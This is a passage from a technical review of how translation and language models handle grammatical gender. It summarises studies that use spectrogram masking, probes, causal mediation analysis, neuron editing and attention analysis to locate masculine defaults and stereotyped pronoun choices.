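| Feminine words that went against that preference | 70–78% | 48–53% |

A model that ignored the speaker's voice would use masculine forms equally often for men and women, so its accuracies for the two groups would add up to about 100%. They add up to 116–122% for the Conformers and 169–172% for the Transformer. A strong masculine prior therefore reduced accuracy less than poor use of the voice did. The gap may not be due to the encoder, since the Transformer was also trained on several target languages and each Conformer on only one.

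### Which sounds carry the gender

The next step was to find the part of the recording that decides the gender. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, had developed a method for this. It starts from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A program divides the picture into regions, blanks out random sets of them, and runs the model again each time. If t is the form the model chose and f the same word in the other gender, the score for a blanked set is

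p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] before blanking − p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] after blanking

Each region's score is the average over all the sets that included it. The ratio matters because blanking a word's sound makes both of its forms less likely. A simpler score based on differences between the probabilities mostly picked out the regions that the model needs to produce the word at all.

Conti and colleagues then blanked the highest-scoring 1–20% of the spectrogram to see whether the gender would change. The Transformer's choice of gender changed in 37–47% of cases. Feminine choices changed far more often than masculine ones: 61% against 19% in Spanish, 67% against 25% in French and 52% against 21% in Italian. This would make sense if the masculine is a default that needs no cue, because there would be nothing to blank out. The Conformers showed a weaker form of the same asymmetry.

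The highest scores were at the first two formants, which lie above the pitch range. These resonances of the mouth and throat distinguish vowels and also differ on average between men and women. Earlier work had assumed that such models judge gender by pitch. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly every successful blanking also removed some of it.

Along the time axis, "I" was most often the most influential word, with the top score in 36–46% of the cases in which the Transformer changed gender. With "my", "me", "I'm" and similar words included, the share was 43–54%, compared with 33–42% over all cases. Other words that often had the top score, such as "was" and "when", tended to stand next to "I", and the software that matched words to sounds was probably slightly off. "I" has no gender in English, but it refers to the person whose gender the model has to determine, and a recording of it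 carries that person's voice. It seems to serve as a gender cue, as "she" or "her" does in written text. For the Conformers, words referring to the speaker had the top score in only 15–20% of the changed cases, which fits their lower accuracy.

These findings rest on the cases that changed, fewer than half of the total, and on two older model designs with a few hundred words per language. Conti and colleagues chose those designs because newer systems learn from data that outsiders cannot inspect. They also do not recommend guessing gender from a voice, which would misgender speakers whose voices do not match expectations.

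### Changing the text and following the training

Researchers can find similar skews in the training text and the output by counting, but they need an experiment to show that the text caused the skew in the output. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran one on OLMo 2, a decoder-only model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They gave the model sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. They kept the pairs in which the model answered correctly when the pronoun matched the stereotype and wrongly when it did not. Then they went back to an earlier version of the model and found the documents in the next stretch of training text that mention those occupations. They changed the stereotypical pronouns in those documents to the other gender and repeated that stretch of training.

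The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both sizes of the model, compared with repeating the same stretch of training on the original text. It shrank both for occupations associated with men, where "he" had become "she", and for those associated with women, where "she" had become "he". A general shift towards feminine pronouns cannot explain both results, so word-specific associations matter here. The gap did not disappear, which is unsurprising because the intervention changed only a short stretch of training and the pronouns it swapped did not always refer to the person with the occupation.

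*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trains a Dutch version of BERT, a model with an encoder and no decoder, from scratch on a controlled corpus. At successive points in training, the study checks whether the model's vectors separate masculine from feminine, and whether an explicit cue in the sentence can override what the model has learned about a word. This is close to the experiment needed for the gradient argument, although a model without a decoder cannot show what happens to a translation.

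*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared more than three million texts written freely by the first OLMo model and its two fine-tuned versions with Dolma, OLMo's training text. Only 28 of 220 occupations in the study's sample occurred more often with feminine than with masculine words. On average, an occupation's split was about 75:25 in one direction or the other in Dolma, and about 85:15 in the base model's texts. Sampling settings made almost no difference, so choosing the most probable word cannot fully explain the larger imbalance.

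Part of this amplification may come from a difference in counting. In Dolma, the team counted every gendered word in a sentence that mentions the occupation, but in the model output they kept only texts whose gendered words all had the same gender. Suppose each text had two such words, drawn independently from a 70:30 split. Then 49% of the texts would be wholly masculine and 9% wholly feminine, and dropping the mixed ones would turn 70:30 into 84:16. Real texts tend to stay with one person, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it would still make the amplification look larger than it is.

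After fine-tuning on instructions, the model was more balanced. A second version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, over-represented women in most occupations. Yet 61% of the gendered words in the instruction data were masculine. The preference data also leaned towards men, though less so in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Training on such pairs rewards the difference between the two answers, which a simple word count would not show.

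Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar mismatch in OLMo 3. They asked four successive versions of the model to write short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. Where the base model would write women and men equally often, these odds correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women. The example answers contained only 7.7% more feminine than masculine words, and where they mentioned the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man. Neither the overall count nor the count for each occupation predicts the model's shift toward female characters.

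The occupations still ranked in the same order, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely. The uncertainty ranges of the three later versions overlap, so the evidence is stronger for a rise over the base model than for a rise from one stage to the next. The prompts may also explain some of the first rise, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction.

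## Tracing gender from the encoder to the decoder

Word counts can show that a translation model uses a gender cue poorly, but not where the failure occurs. The encoder may never represent the cue, or the decoder may have access to it and produce the masculine form anyway. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, examined the internals of a French-to-English model to find out which happens. The team published two further studies of this kind of model in 2022.

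### The baker and her work

All three studies use sentences like *La boulangère a terminé son travail* ("The baker has finished her work"), in which the article and the noun show the baker's gender but *son* does not.

The team filled the pattern with the masculine and feminine forms of nearly 1,700 occupations, producing 3,394 sentences, half for each gender. In 53% of them, both the article and the noun show the gender. In 24% only the article does, as in *la cinéaste* (the film-maker), and in 15% only the noun does, because *le* and *la* both shorten to *l'* before a vowel. The remaining 8%, such as those about *l'artiste*, contain no gender cue.

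The model was a Transformer with 76 million parameters, trained on parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and text from the web. In one of the 2022 studies, Wisniewski and colleagues compared it with mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model that has 610 million parameters and was trained on at least a hundred times as many English sentences.

| French subject | Correct pronoun, 76M model | Correct pronoun, mBART |
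|---|---|---|
| *le* + masculine noun | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| *le* + noun with one form for both genders | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| *la* + feminine noun | 33.1% | 60.6% |
| *la* + noun with one form for both genders | 31.9% | 65.4% |

mBART is much better at "her", but a gap of 12 to 19 points remains. Newer and larger models have not closed such gaps by size alone. In English-to-Italian translation, Manna and colleagues report that mBART got both versions of a minimal pair right in 38.5% of cases, slightly more often than the best of their three decoder-only models, each with 7 billion parameters.

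The small model scored low for women, but "his" accounts for only about 45% of its errors across all the sentences with a feminine cue. For *la* with a feminine noun, the 2021 results were 33% "her", 19% "his" and 48% neither. The last group includes "its", "their", translations without a possessive, and garbled sentences.

"Its" is a natural mistake for this model because *son* corresponds to "its" in 28% of cases in the training text, to "his" in 18% and to "her" in 6%. Some feminine job titles also name machines. *Cafetière*, for example, can mean a woman who runs a café, but it usually means a coffee maker. The model also used neither "his" nor "her" in some sentences about men, though less often (15–26%).

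The article affects this model's choice of pronoun more than the noun's ending does. For feminine nouns after *l'*, such as *l'adjointe* (the assistant), only the ending shows the gender, and the model wrote "her" in 7% of these sentences and "his" in 59%. When only the article shows the gender, as with *la* before a noun that has the same form for both genders, the model wrote "her" in 32%.

In 2021, the European Commission's translation service, eTranslation, already did much better, choosing the right pronoun in 91% of all sentences and in 92–94% of those with a feminine cue. Yet when the French sentence had no gender cue, eTranslation wrote "his" 94% of the time. A system can therefore use gender cues well and still default strongly to the masculine when there are none.

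### Reading gender from the vectors

To see how far the gender cue spread, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. The probe received the vector of a single token, such as *terminé*, and predicted whether the subject of the sentence was masculine or feminine. The team trained it on three quarters of the sentences and tested it on the rest. They left out the vectors of the French subject, so the probe could succeed only if information about gender had spread to other words.

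By the last encoder layer, gender information had spread to every token in the sentence. The probes' average accuracy rose from 74% in the first encoder layer to 88% in the last, and their accuracy on the full stop rose from 60% to 86%. In the decoder, probes on the vector for "the", which is the same word for both genders, were right 88–92% of the time. When the team shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes were not simply memorising sentences. Even a perfect probe could score only about 96%, because it would have to guess on the 8% of sentences that have no cue.

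The team then added an adjective with a clear gender to the French sentences, as in *le surveillant français*, and accuracy in the last layer rose to 97–100%. A distracting clause had little effect on accuracy, which was still 80–91% for *Le surveillant que cette femme critiquait a terminé son travail* ("The supervisor whom that woman criticised has finished his work").

Replacing the article with *chaque* (each), which has one form for both genders, lowered accuracy to about 70%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because nearly a third of the sentences then had no gender cue. If the probes guessed at random on those sentences, their accuracy on the others fell from about 91% to 80%. This again suggests that much of the gender information comes from the article.

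The encoder builds up information about the subject's gender over its layers and holds it in the vector for *son*, from which a probe can predict the gender with 90% accuracy. Yet the same network writes "her" for at most a third of female subjects.

### Why presence does not prove use

A network can carry information that plays no part in its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, almost the same as for models trained on an equal amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models started from random vectors instead,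 probes recovered tense with 60–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

To test whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes. Wisniewski and colleagues distinguished three ways gender could reach the English pronoun. Cross-attention could take it directly from the French subject. Gender could also pass through the English noun, whose vector the decoder has already built, or through *son*, whose vector contains the gender by the time it leaves the encoder.

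They tested the last route by replacing the final encoder vector for *son* in every sentence. One replacement came from *La pharmacienne a terminé son travail*, a sentence about a female pharmacist that the model translates correctly. With this feminine vector, the share of "her" over the whole test set rose from 13.4% to 17.3%, mostly by replacing "its" and other alternatives, while the share of "his" hardly changed (57.1% to 56.8%). A masculine vector, or an average of all the vectors for *son*, changed almost nothing. The decoder therefore barely uses the gender information in this word's vector, even though probes can easily detect it.

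The team's French-language article went further. In it, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, measured how much the French subject influences the probability of "his":

r = 1 − P(his | feminine subject) / P(his | masculine subject)

r is 0 if the subject's gender makes no difference and 1 if a feminine subject rules out "his". The average was 0.46, so switching the subject from masculine to feminine cut the probability of "his" by nearly half. The team next averaged the final encoder vectors for *son* over the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence, so that both versions had the same vector for that word. The median of r went from 0.558 to 0.559. Doing the same with the vectors for the occupation gave a median of 0.549.

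The only change with a large effect was replacing *son* at the very start of the encoder with the vector for an unknown word, which lowered the median to 0.34. But this change also removes the reason for writing a possessive at all, and the team suspects that it made words such as "the" more likely.

From these small effects, Wisniewski and colleagues infer that most of the imbalance between "his" and "her" comes from associations between English words, which the decoder has learned through its self-attention. They call this the most realistic reading and say that it needs confirmation. The results could also fit another explanation. Each experiment changed only one French word, but the probes had found gender in all the French words. If the decoder draws on several copies of the same information, removing any one will make little difference, even though the decoder uses them all. Averaging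 the noun, for example, leaves *la* as it was. Neutralising the article and the noun together, and then adding the other words one by one, would show how much redundancy there is.

### What the French adds to an English language model

A comparison with a language model avoids the problem of redundancy, because it takes away the whole French sentence at once. Wisniewski and colleagues made the translator and an English-only language model follow the correct translation up to "The baker has finished" and recorded the probability that each gave to "his" and "her" as the next word. These are the averages, with the odds worked out from them:

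| French subject | Language model: his / her | Odds | Translator: his / her | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *la* + feminine noun | 0.158 / 0.022 | 7.2 : 1 | 0.278 / 0.216 | 1.3 : 1 |
| *la* + noun with one form | 0.098 / 0.022 | 4.5 : 1 | 0.213 / 0.248 | 0.9 : 1 |
| *le* + masculine noun | 0.158 / 0.022 | 7.2 : 1 | 0.589 / 0.037 | 15.9 : 1 |
| *l'* + noun with one form | 0.109 / 0.016 | 6.8 : 1 | 0.485 / 0.074 | 6.6 : 1 |

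Take the first row, which covers sentences like the one about *la boulangère*. Before the model uses any French, "his" is about seven times as likely as "her". The French raises both probabilities, since *son* calls for a possessive, but it raises "her" far more: tenfold, against less than twofold for "his". In Bayes' rule, the evidence factor is therefore about 0.18:

1.3 ≈ 7.2 × 0.18

The source cuts the odds for "his" by a factor of about 5.6, but "his" is still more likely than "her". Making "her" more likely would take a factor of more than 7.2.

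A masculine subject, by comparison, multiplies the odds for "his" by only 2.2, so by this measure the model responds more strongly to the feminine cue. The feminine cue still fails because the odds for "her" start much lower.

These figures are averages, and "his" is not the more probable pronoun in every sentence. When the model translated freely, it wrote "her" more often than "his" for this kind of subject (33% against 19%). One likely reason for the difference is that the probabilities were calculated from the correct beginning of each English sentence, including rare occupations that the model would have mistranslated on its own.

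The language model is also only a stand-in for the translator's own prior. To calculate that prior exactly, one would have to average the translator's predictions over every possible French sentence x, weighted by how likely it is given the English so far:

p(word | English so far) = Σₓ p(word | English so far, x) × P(x | English so far)

Nobody can compute this sum. A separate language model learns from the same English sentences, but it has its own parameters and receives no French input. The translator's decoder always had the French during training, so its preference for "his" may be stronger or weaker than the language model's.

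*Improving Language Model Integration for Neural Machine Translation* (Herold, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways to approximate the translator's prior in English-to-German translation. One used a separate language model, and another set the encoder's output to zero, as Conti and colleagues did with speech. The separate model predicted German text far better, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 110 against 251. But Herold and colleagues point out that predicting German better doesn't necessarily make a model closer to the translator's prior.

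They aimed to cancel out that prior so that a language model with more training text could replace it. The best method for this kept most of the translator's parameters and retrained only a small part that replaced cross-attention. It scored 31.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 31.2 for the separate language model and 30.8 for the method that used zeros. These differences are modest, and none of the tests covered gender.

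In the French experiment, the sentences without a gender cue allow a rough check of this approximation. The French in them cannot favour either pronoun, so the translator's odds should be close to its prior. Those odds were 6.6 to 1, and the language model's were 6.8 to 1 for the same English beginnings, so the approximation seems good in this case.

### Rare feminine nouns in pieces

Most feminine job titles are rare, and only about 10% of the feminine nouns in the test were single tokens, compared with about 25% of the masculine ones. Wisniewski and colleagues grouped the pronoun probabilities by the number of tokens in the noun. When a feminine noun was a single token, "her" was more probable than "his", by 0.315 to 0.232. With two tokens the pronouns were almost level (0.238 and 0.251), and with four or more "his" was more probable, by 0.289 to 0.176. For masculine nouns the number of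 tokens made hardly any difference, and the probability of "his" stayed between 0.54 and 0.57.

Splitting could help the model identify a noun's gender, because pieces such as *-ienne* and *-ière* occur only in the feminine nouns of the test. But the model makes little use of such endings. Among the most common final pieces in feminine nouns, "her" was more likely than "his" only after *-atrice* and *-trice*. The splits are also based on statistics rather than grammar, so the same ending can appear as *-euse* in one noun and *-use* in another, which makes it harder for the model to learn what the ending means.

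The comparison does not separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity. A noun split into four pieces is also rare in the training text or absent from it, and about 29% of the nouns do not occur there at all. Eluz and colleagues detected no separate effect of splitting once they controlled for frequency. They also tested splitting directly in translation from English, by adding the German, Spanish and Hebrew job titles to the model's vocabulary as whole words and then training it further.

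Compared with the same further training on the old vocabulary, the gap between masculine and feminine forms shrank only slightly in German, and BLEU fell by more than two points. In Spanish, the gap between the genders grew while the gap due to stereotypes shrank. In Hebrew, the bias measures got worse.

Their experiment concerned words that the model writes, and a lost ending might matter more in words that it reads, such as the French nouns. Still, rarity is the better-supported explanation, and a finer vocabulary alone would probably not preserve the feminine gender of *la boulangère*.

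### Gradients by layer, and a changed loss

Wisniewski and colleagues used the trained model to check whether the encoder learns less from sentences about men than from sentences about women. They ran one training step on all the sentences with a masculine subject and another on all those with a feminine subject, then compared the size of the gradients in each layer. The table gives the masculine gradient divided by the feminine one, with layers numbered from 0.

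| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.729 | 0.770 |
| Decoder | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.950 |

Every ratio is below one, so the feminine sentences required larger corrections throughout the network. The difference was greater in the encoder (average ratio 0.70) than in the decoder (0.78). The team takes this as a sign that training was still adjusting the encoder to extract gender from the French.

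The contrast between the encoder and decoder is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from one decoder layer, the last in the table. Without that layer, the decoder's average is 0.75. The gradients also combine the errors on every word of the sentence. Feminine French nouns are rarer, so the model is probably worse at translating feminine occupations as well as feminine pronouns, and this alone would make the feminine gradients larger. Gradients from only the pronoun would have been a cleaner test.

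The team then tried to strengthen the signal by changing the loss. They replaced cross-entropy with the softmax-margin loss, which adds a cost to the scores of particular wrong words:

L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + cost(j, c))

Here z_c is the score of the correct word c, and the cost is zero except in four cases: "his" or "its" where "her" is correct, and "her" or "its" where "his" is correct. During training, the cost inflates the wrong pronoun's probability, so the model has to score the correct one higher by a clear margin before the gradient approaches zero.

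Suppose that "his" and "her" are the only options, that "her" is correct, and that the odds are 1.3 to 1 for "his", as for the baker. The probability of "her" is then 0.44, and the gradient on its score is −0.56. A made-up cost of 1 multiplies the odds for "his" by e, which raises them to about 3.5 to 1. The probability of "her" in the calculation drops to 0.22, and the gradient changes to −0.78.

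With this loss, the model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points to 35.3% for *la* with a feminine noun, and by 3.2 points to 35.1% for *la* with a noun that has one form. Accuracy for masculine subjects with *le* changed by at most 0.2 points. Other penalties and other pairs of words did no better in early trials.

Wisniewski and colleagues regard the gain as confirmation that cross-entropy fails to make the encoder learn the cue. The result gives some support to this view, because the loss penalises errors on "his" and "her" equally and so does not simply reward the feminine. But about 65% of the pronouns for women were still wrong. The loss also penalises "its", which was a common error especially for women. Part of the gain may therefore come from replacing "its" with "her", with no change in the preference for "his" over "her". The published accuracy figures do not separate this effect from a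 weaker preference for "his".

### When the encoder has the gender and the translation is still wrong

In speech translation, the speaker's voice may be the only gender cue, which allows a sharper comparison between what the encoder contains and what the decoder writes. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from a model's speech vectors whether the speaker's pronoun is "she" or "he". The probes include an attention step that picks out the useful moments in a recording, much as a decoder does through cross-attention.

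They tested the multilingual Transformer that Conti and colleagues later examined, along with two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. The newer systems connect a speech encoder to a text translator through an adapter, which compresses the speech vectors and converts them into a form the translator can use. In the table, a probe score of about 50 is no better than chance.

| Range over Spanish, French and Italian | Probe score | Correct gender for women | Correct gender for men |
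|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 93–96 | 76–81% | 91–94% |
| ZeroSwot, after the adapter | 61–62 | 46–54% | 70–78% |
| SeamlessM4T, after the adapter | 52–56 | 12–18% | 89–91% |

The newer systems produce better translations overall, but their adapters remove most of the information about the speaker's gender. ZeroSwot's probe score was 89–90 before the adapter. When little of this information remains, the translations default to masculine forms, most strongly in SeamlessM4T.

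Probe scores and translation accuracy are almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99). But that figure is based on nine points in three tight clusters, one for each model, and the models differ in many ways besides their adapters. Conti and colleagues later blanked out parts of the sound, and those experiments are better evidence that the Transformer uses the voice.

The Transformer's own errors are more informative about the decoder. The probe classified about 99% of the women's recordings correctly, yet the Transformer used masculine forms for roughly a fifth of the words that referred to these women. Fucci and colleagues counted the cases in which the probe was right and the translation wrong. A woman's voice received a masculine translation 33 times in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian, whereas a man's voice received a feminine translation 4, 4 and 2 times. A masculine prior that sometimes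 outweighs the voice would produce this imbalance. If the decoder had no such prior and only used the gender information unreliably, the errors should be much more evenly divided.

The team examined these cases by hand and found several apparent causes. Some errors seem to come from grammar. In one, the model may have attached "involved" to "space community" instead of to the speaker. Other errors concern occupations and roles that people tend to associate with men, including goalkeeper and bridge builder. One woman describes herself as "a researcher, a professor and a new parent". The Italian translation uses the feminine *ricercatrice* for "researcher" but then the masculine *professore* for "professor", even though the decoder already had access to both the woman's voice and its own feminine noun.

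## Attention heads, neurons and the words a model relies on

Probes can detect gender in nearly every vector of a translation model, but the gender information in many of those vectors may not affect the translation. Researchers have examined attention heads and neurons to find the parts of the model that do affect it. Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate attention in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number, such as one entry in a token's vector. As with whole vectors, researchers change a head or neuron to test whether the output depends on it.

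### Swapping "nurse" for "man"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted a statistical method for this. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. The drug then affects the illness both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and an attention head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

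Their main model was GPT-2, which is decoder-only. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds of "he" were 0.14 to 1. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the odds 13.1 to 1. The total effect is the proportional change in the odds:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect of a component, the team kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the component the activation it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence and held the component at its "nurse" value:

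indirect effect = odds("nurse", component from "man") / odds("nurse") − 1

direct effect = odds("man", component from "nurse") / odds("nurse") − 1

Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a group of neurons in the "nurse" sentence raises the odds from 0.14 to 0.42. The indirect effect is then 2. If the odds in the "man" sentence are 7 when the same neurons keep their "nurse" values, the direct effect is 49. These neurons would carry some of the gender information, but most of it would reach the pronoun by other routes.

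Across 2,873 sentences about 169 occupations, the average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the effect comes from training. The total effect reflects word meaning as well as stereotyping, because "man" is masculine by definition. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but favored "he" by 13.1 to 1 after "man" would still have a total effect of 12.1.

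Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem. It uses sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compares the continuation "was caring", which suits the nurse, with "was screaming", which suits the farmer. In an unbiased model, changing "she" to "he" would not change the relative odds of the two continuations. The average effect of this change rose from 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. These averages exclude sentences with negative or very small effects, but the average also rose when those sentences were included, from 0.01 to 0.66.

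### Few components, with some qualifications

In these sentences, the team replaced the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six chosen were in two middle layers. One of the most influential heads gave most weight to the stereotypical occupation, and another gave most to the other person in the sentence.

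Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is the net result of increases and reductions. The best ten can therefore match it even if other heads also contribute.

Neurons gave a similar result in the sentences about nurses and men. Replacing about 4% of them matched the effect of replacing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer. They were concentrated this early partly because of the experiment's design. Replacing the whole word vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, and any change there can spread through every later layer.

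Vig and colleagues also found that the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while the effect of all of them together was 112. Some of this gap, which they describe as synergy, comes from measuring effects as ratios. For example, if ten neurons each raise the odds by 50%, their separate effects of 0.5 add up to 5, but together they multiply the odds by about 58 even if they do not interact.

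The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right. Results for BERT, which has only an encoder, depended on how the team scored the continuations, and none of the five additional models showed GPT-2's pattern of early neurons. The exact locations therefore do not apply to an encoder-decoder translator, which also has cross-attention.

### What debiasing changes inside a model

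Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same method to compare GPT-2 before and after two attempts to reduce bias. One trained the model further on text with the gendered words swapped. The other increased dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and may weaken its associations. The total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped words and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons that changed most were in the word vectors and the first layer, and the most influential heads were in different layers than before.

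Other measures of bias gave different results. Swapping words slightly lowered the share of sentence pairs in which GPT-2 preferred the stereotypical version, from 56.9% to 55.0%, while dropout raised it to 57.6%. On one sentence-level version of Caliskan and colleagues' association test, both treatments increased the effect size from about zero to 0.85 or more.

Training the model to detect toxic comments reduced the total effect the most, to 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that such training may further debias the model. But with an effect this small, replacing "engineer" with "woman" hardly changes the odds of "she", and Vig and colleagues reported the same figure for an untrained network. The model may instead have lost much of its ability to predict pronouns.

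The published averages should also be read with caution, because the overall average (2.87) is lower than both the average for occupations associated with men (3.96) and the average for those associated with women (30.2), when it should normally lie between them.

### Newer experiments on language models

More recent studies have looked for individual neurons involved in gender bias in larger decoder-only models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) examined how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". Several neurons had activations with opposite signs in the two sentences. One neuron, in head 7 of layer 18, makes masculine words more likely when its activation is positive and feminine words more likely when it is negative. Its activation was 0.38 for the guard and −0.41 for the nurse, so the same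 neuron supports both stereotypes.

They also ranked heads by how much each contributed directly to the predicted word, and by how much the gender gap shrank when they set the head's parameters to zero. Only four heads appeared in both lists of 20. Removing a head that adds gender information directly to the final prediction therefore does not always reduce the gap much.

Removing neurons can also mislead researchers. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled two neurons that ranked highly for both sentences, reading comprehension fell from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. These neurons support the model's general functioning, but researchers who measured only the change in gendered words could have mistaken them for the source of the bias.

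*It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts that make the same request in wording associated with women or with men. The study swaps activations between the two, a technique called activation patching, and finds the largest effects in layers 0–7. Probes for the style of wording also peak in this range, at layer 5. This agreement is useful evidence that the model uses information about wording style. But the study measures any change in the predicted words, whereas Vig and colleagues measured a change in the odds of particular gendered answers.

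*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies activation replacement to models that answer questions about pictures, reversing the gender cue in the picture. It calculates the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect, which is valid only if the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Vig and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that this was approximately true for the main heads in GPT-2. The 2026 paper describes its results as sensitivity to replacement and does not claim to have identified the model's natural causal pathways.

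Even if shifting a model's activations along some direction changes its decisions, gender does not necessarily affect those decisions through that direction in ordinary use. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) took a model's average vector for statements by experts, subtracted its average for statements by novices, and used the difference as a direction of "expertise". Moving Llama-3-8B's activations against this direction cut the share of job applicants it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. But replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt produced no significant overall difference in expertise scores, although there were differences within some occupations.

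### Changing neurons in a translator

The closest counterpart in an encoder-decoder model is older. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained recurrent translators on United Nations documents. They looked for encoder neurons whose activation on an English word predicts the gender of the matching Spanish word, then changed those neurons before the decoder began:

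new activation = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current gender, μ₂ is its average for the desired one, and β sets the size of the change. A β of −1 gives exactly μ₂.

Changing the five best gender neurons gave the Spanish word the desired gender in 21% of cases, and changing more did not help. The best rate for singular and plural was 37%. Changing a single tense neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases. Bau and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads gender over more neurons than it does tense.

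Spanish vocabulary may also explain the low success rate. A verb has both a past and a present form, but most nouns for things have only one gender. To make "the interested parties" masculine, the model had to replace *partes* with a different noun, *partidos*, which normally means political parties. "Questions" likewise changed from *cuestiones* to *temas*. A low success rate for words like these is weak evidence about *doctor* and *doctora*, where the model only has to choose the other form. The experiment also didn't change the decoder, so the decoder's prior could have cancelled some of the changes.

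### Attention to "he" and "she"

The most detailed evidence on gender in Transformer translators comes from observing attention without changing it. Manna and colleagues (2025) examined three encoder-decoder models that translate English into Italian. They measured how much weight each encoder head gives to the pronoun when it updates the occupation's vector, for example to "she" when it updates "librarian" in "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books".

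The sentences had about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word a weight of about 0.08. In OPUS-MT, one head in an early layer gave weights well above this level. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two such heads, in deeper layers. A few heads attended strongly to feminine pronouns, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more diffuse, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some heads attended more to feminine pronouns and others to masculine ones. Cross-attention showed no notable pattern.

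A masculine default could explain both this difference and the similar asymmetry that Conti and colleagues found when they blanked out sections of speech recordings.

But the 2025 study used only minimal pairs in which the model had translated both versions correctly, and 62–82% of those concerned occupations associated with women. In most pairs, "she" therefore matched the stereotype and "he" went against it. The concentrated attention could reflect a familiar combination of words instead of the feminine cue. Because the study left out incorrect translations, it also can't show whether attention was weaker in them.

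In 2026, Manna and colleagues repeated the analysis on three related decoder-only models. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is a version trained further on translations and other text, and TowerInstruct has additional training on translation instructions. This time they measured attention from the Italian occupation word and its article back to the English pronoun. In head 10 of layer 15, the average weight on feminine pronouns rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct.

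To check whether the head was responding to pronouns in general, the team measured its attention to the pronoun while the models translated the word for the other person in the sentence, such as the analyst when "she" refers to the librarian. The weight was only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in the three models. The prompt took up almost the same share of attention in each model, so differences in prompt format do not explain the rise.

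These checks show that the head is selective, but not that it determines the translation. Most of the increase in weight came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, yet TowerBase was no better than Llama 2 at getting both versions of a minimal pair right. That improved only with TowerInstruct, when the weight rose by just 0.02. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to find the cue in the earlier training and to use it when trained on instructions. It is equally possible that this head has little influence on the final choice. The team calls its evidence correlational and recommends experiments that change the activations.

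### Does attention explain a decision?

An attention weight only partly determines a head's output. The effect of attending to "her" also depends on the size of the value vector that the weight multiplies and on whether later layers use the result, so a small weight can have more effect than a large one. Because earlier layers spread gender information to other words, a head can also receive it without giving any weight to the pronoun.

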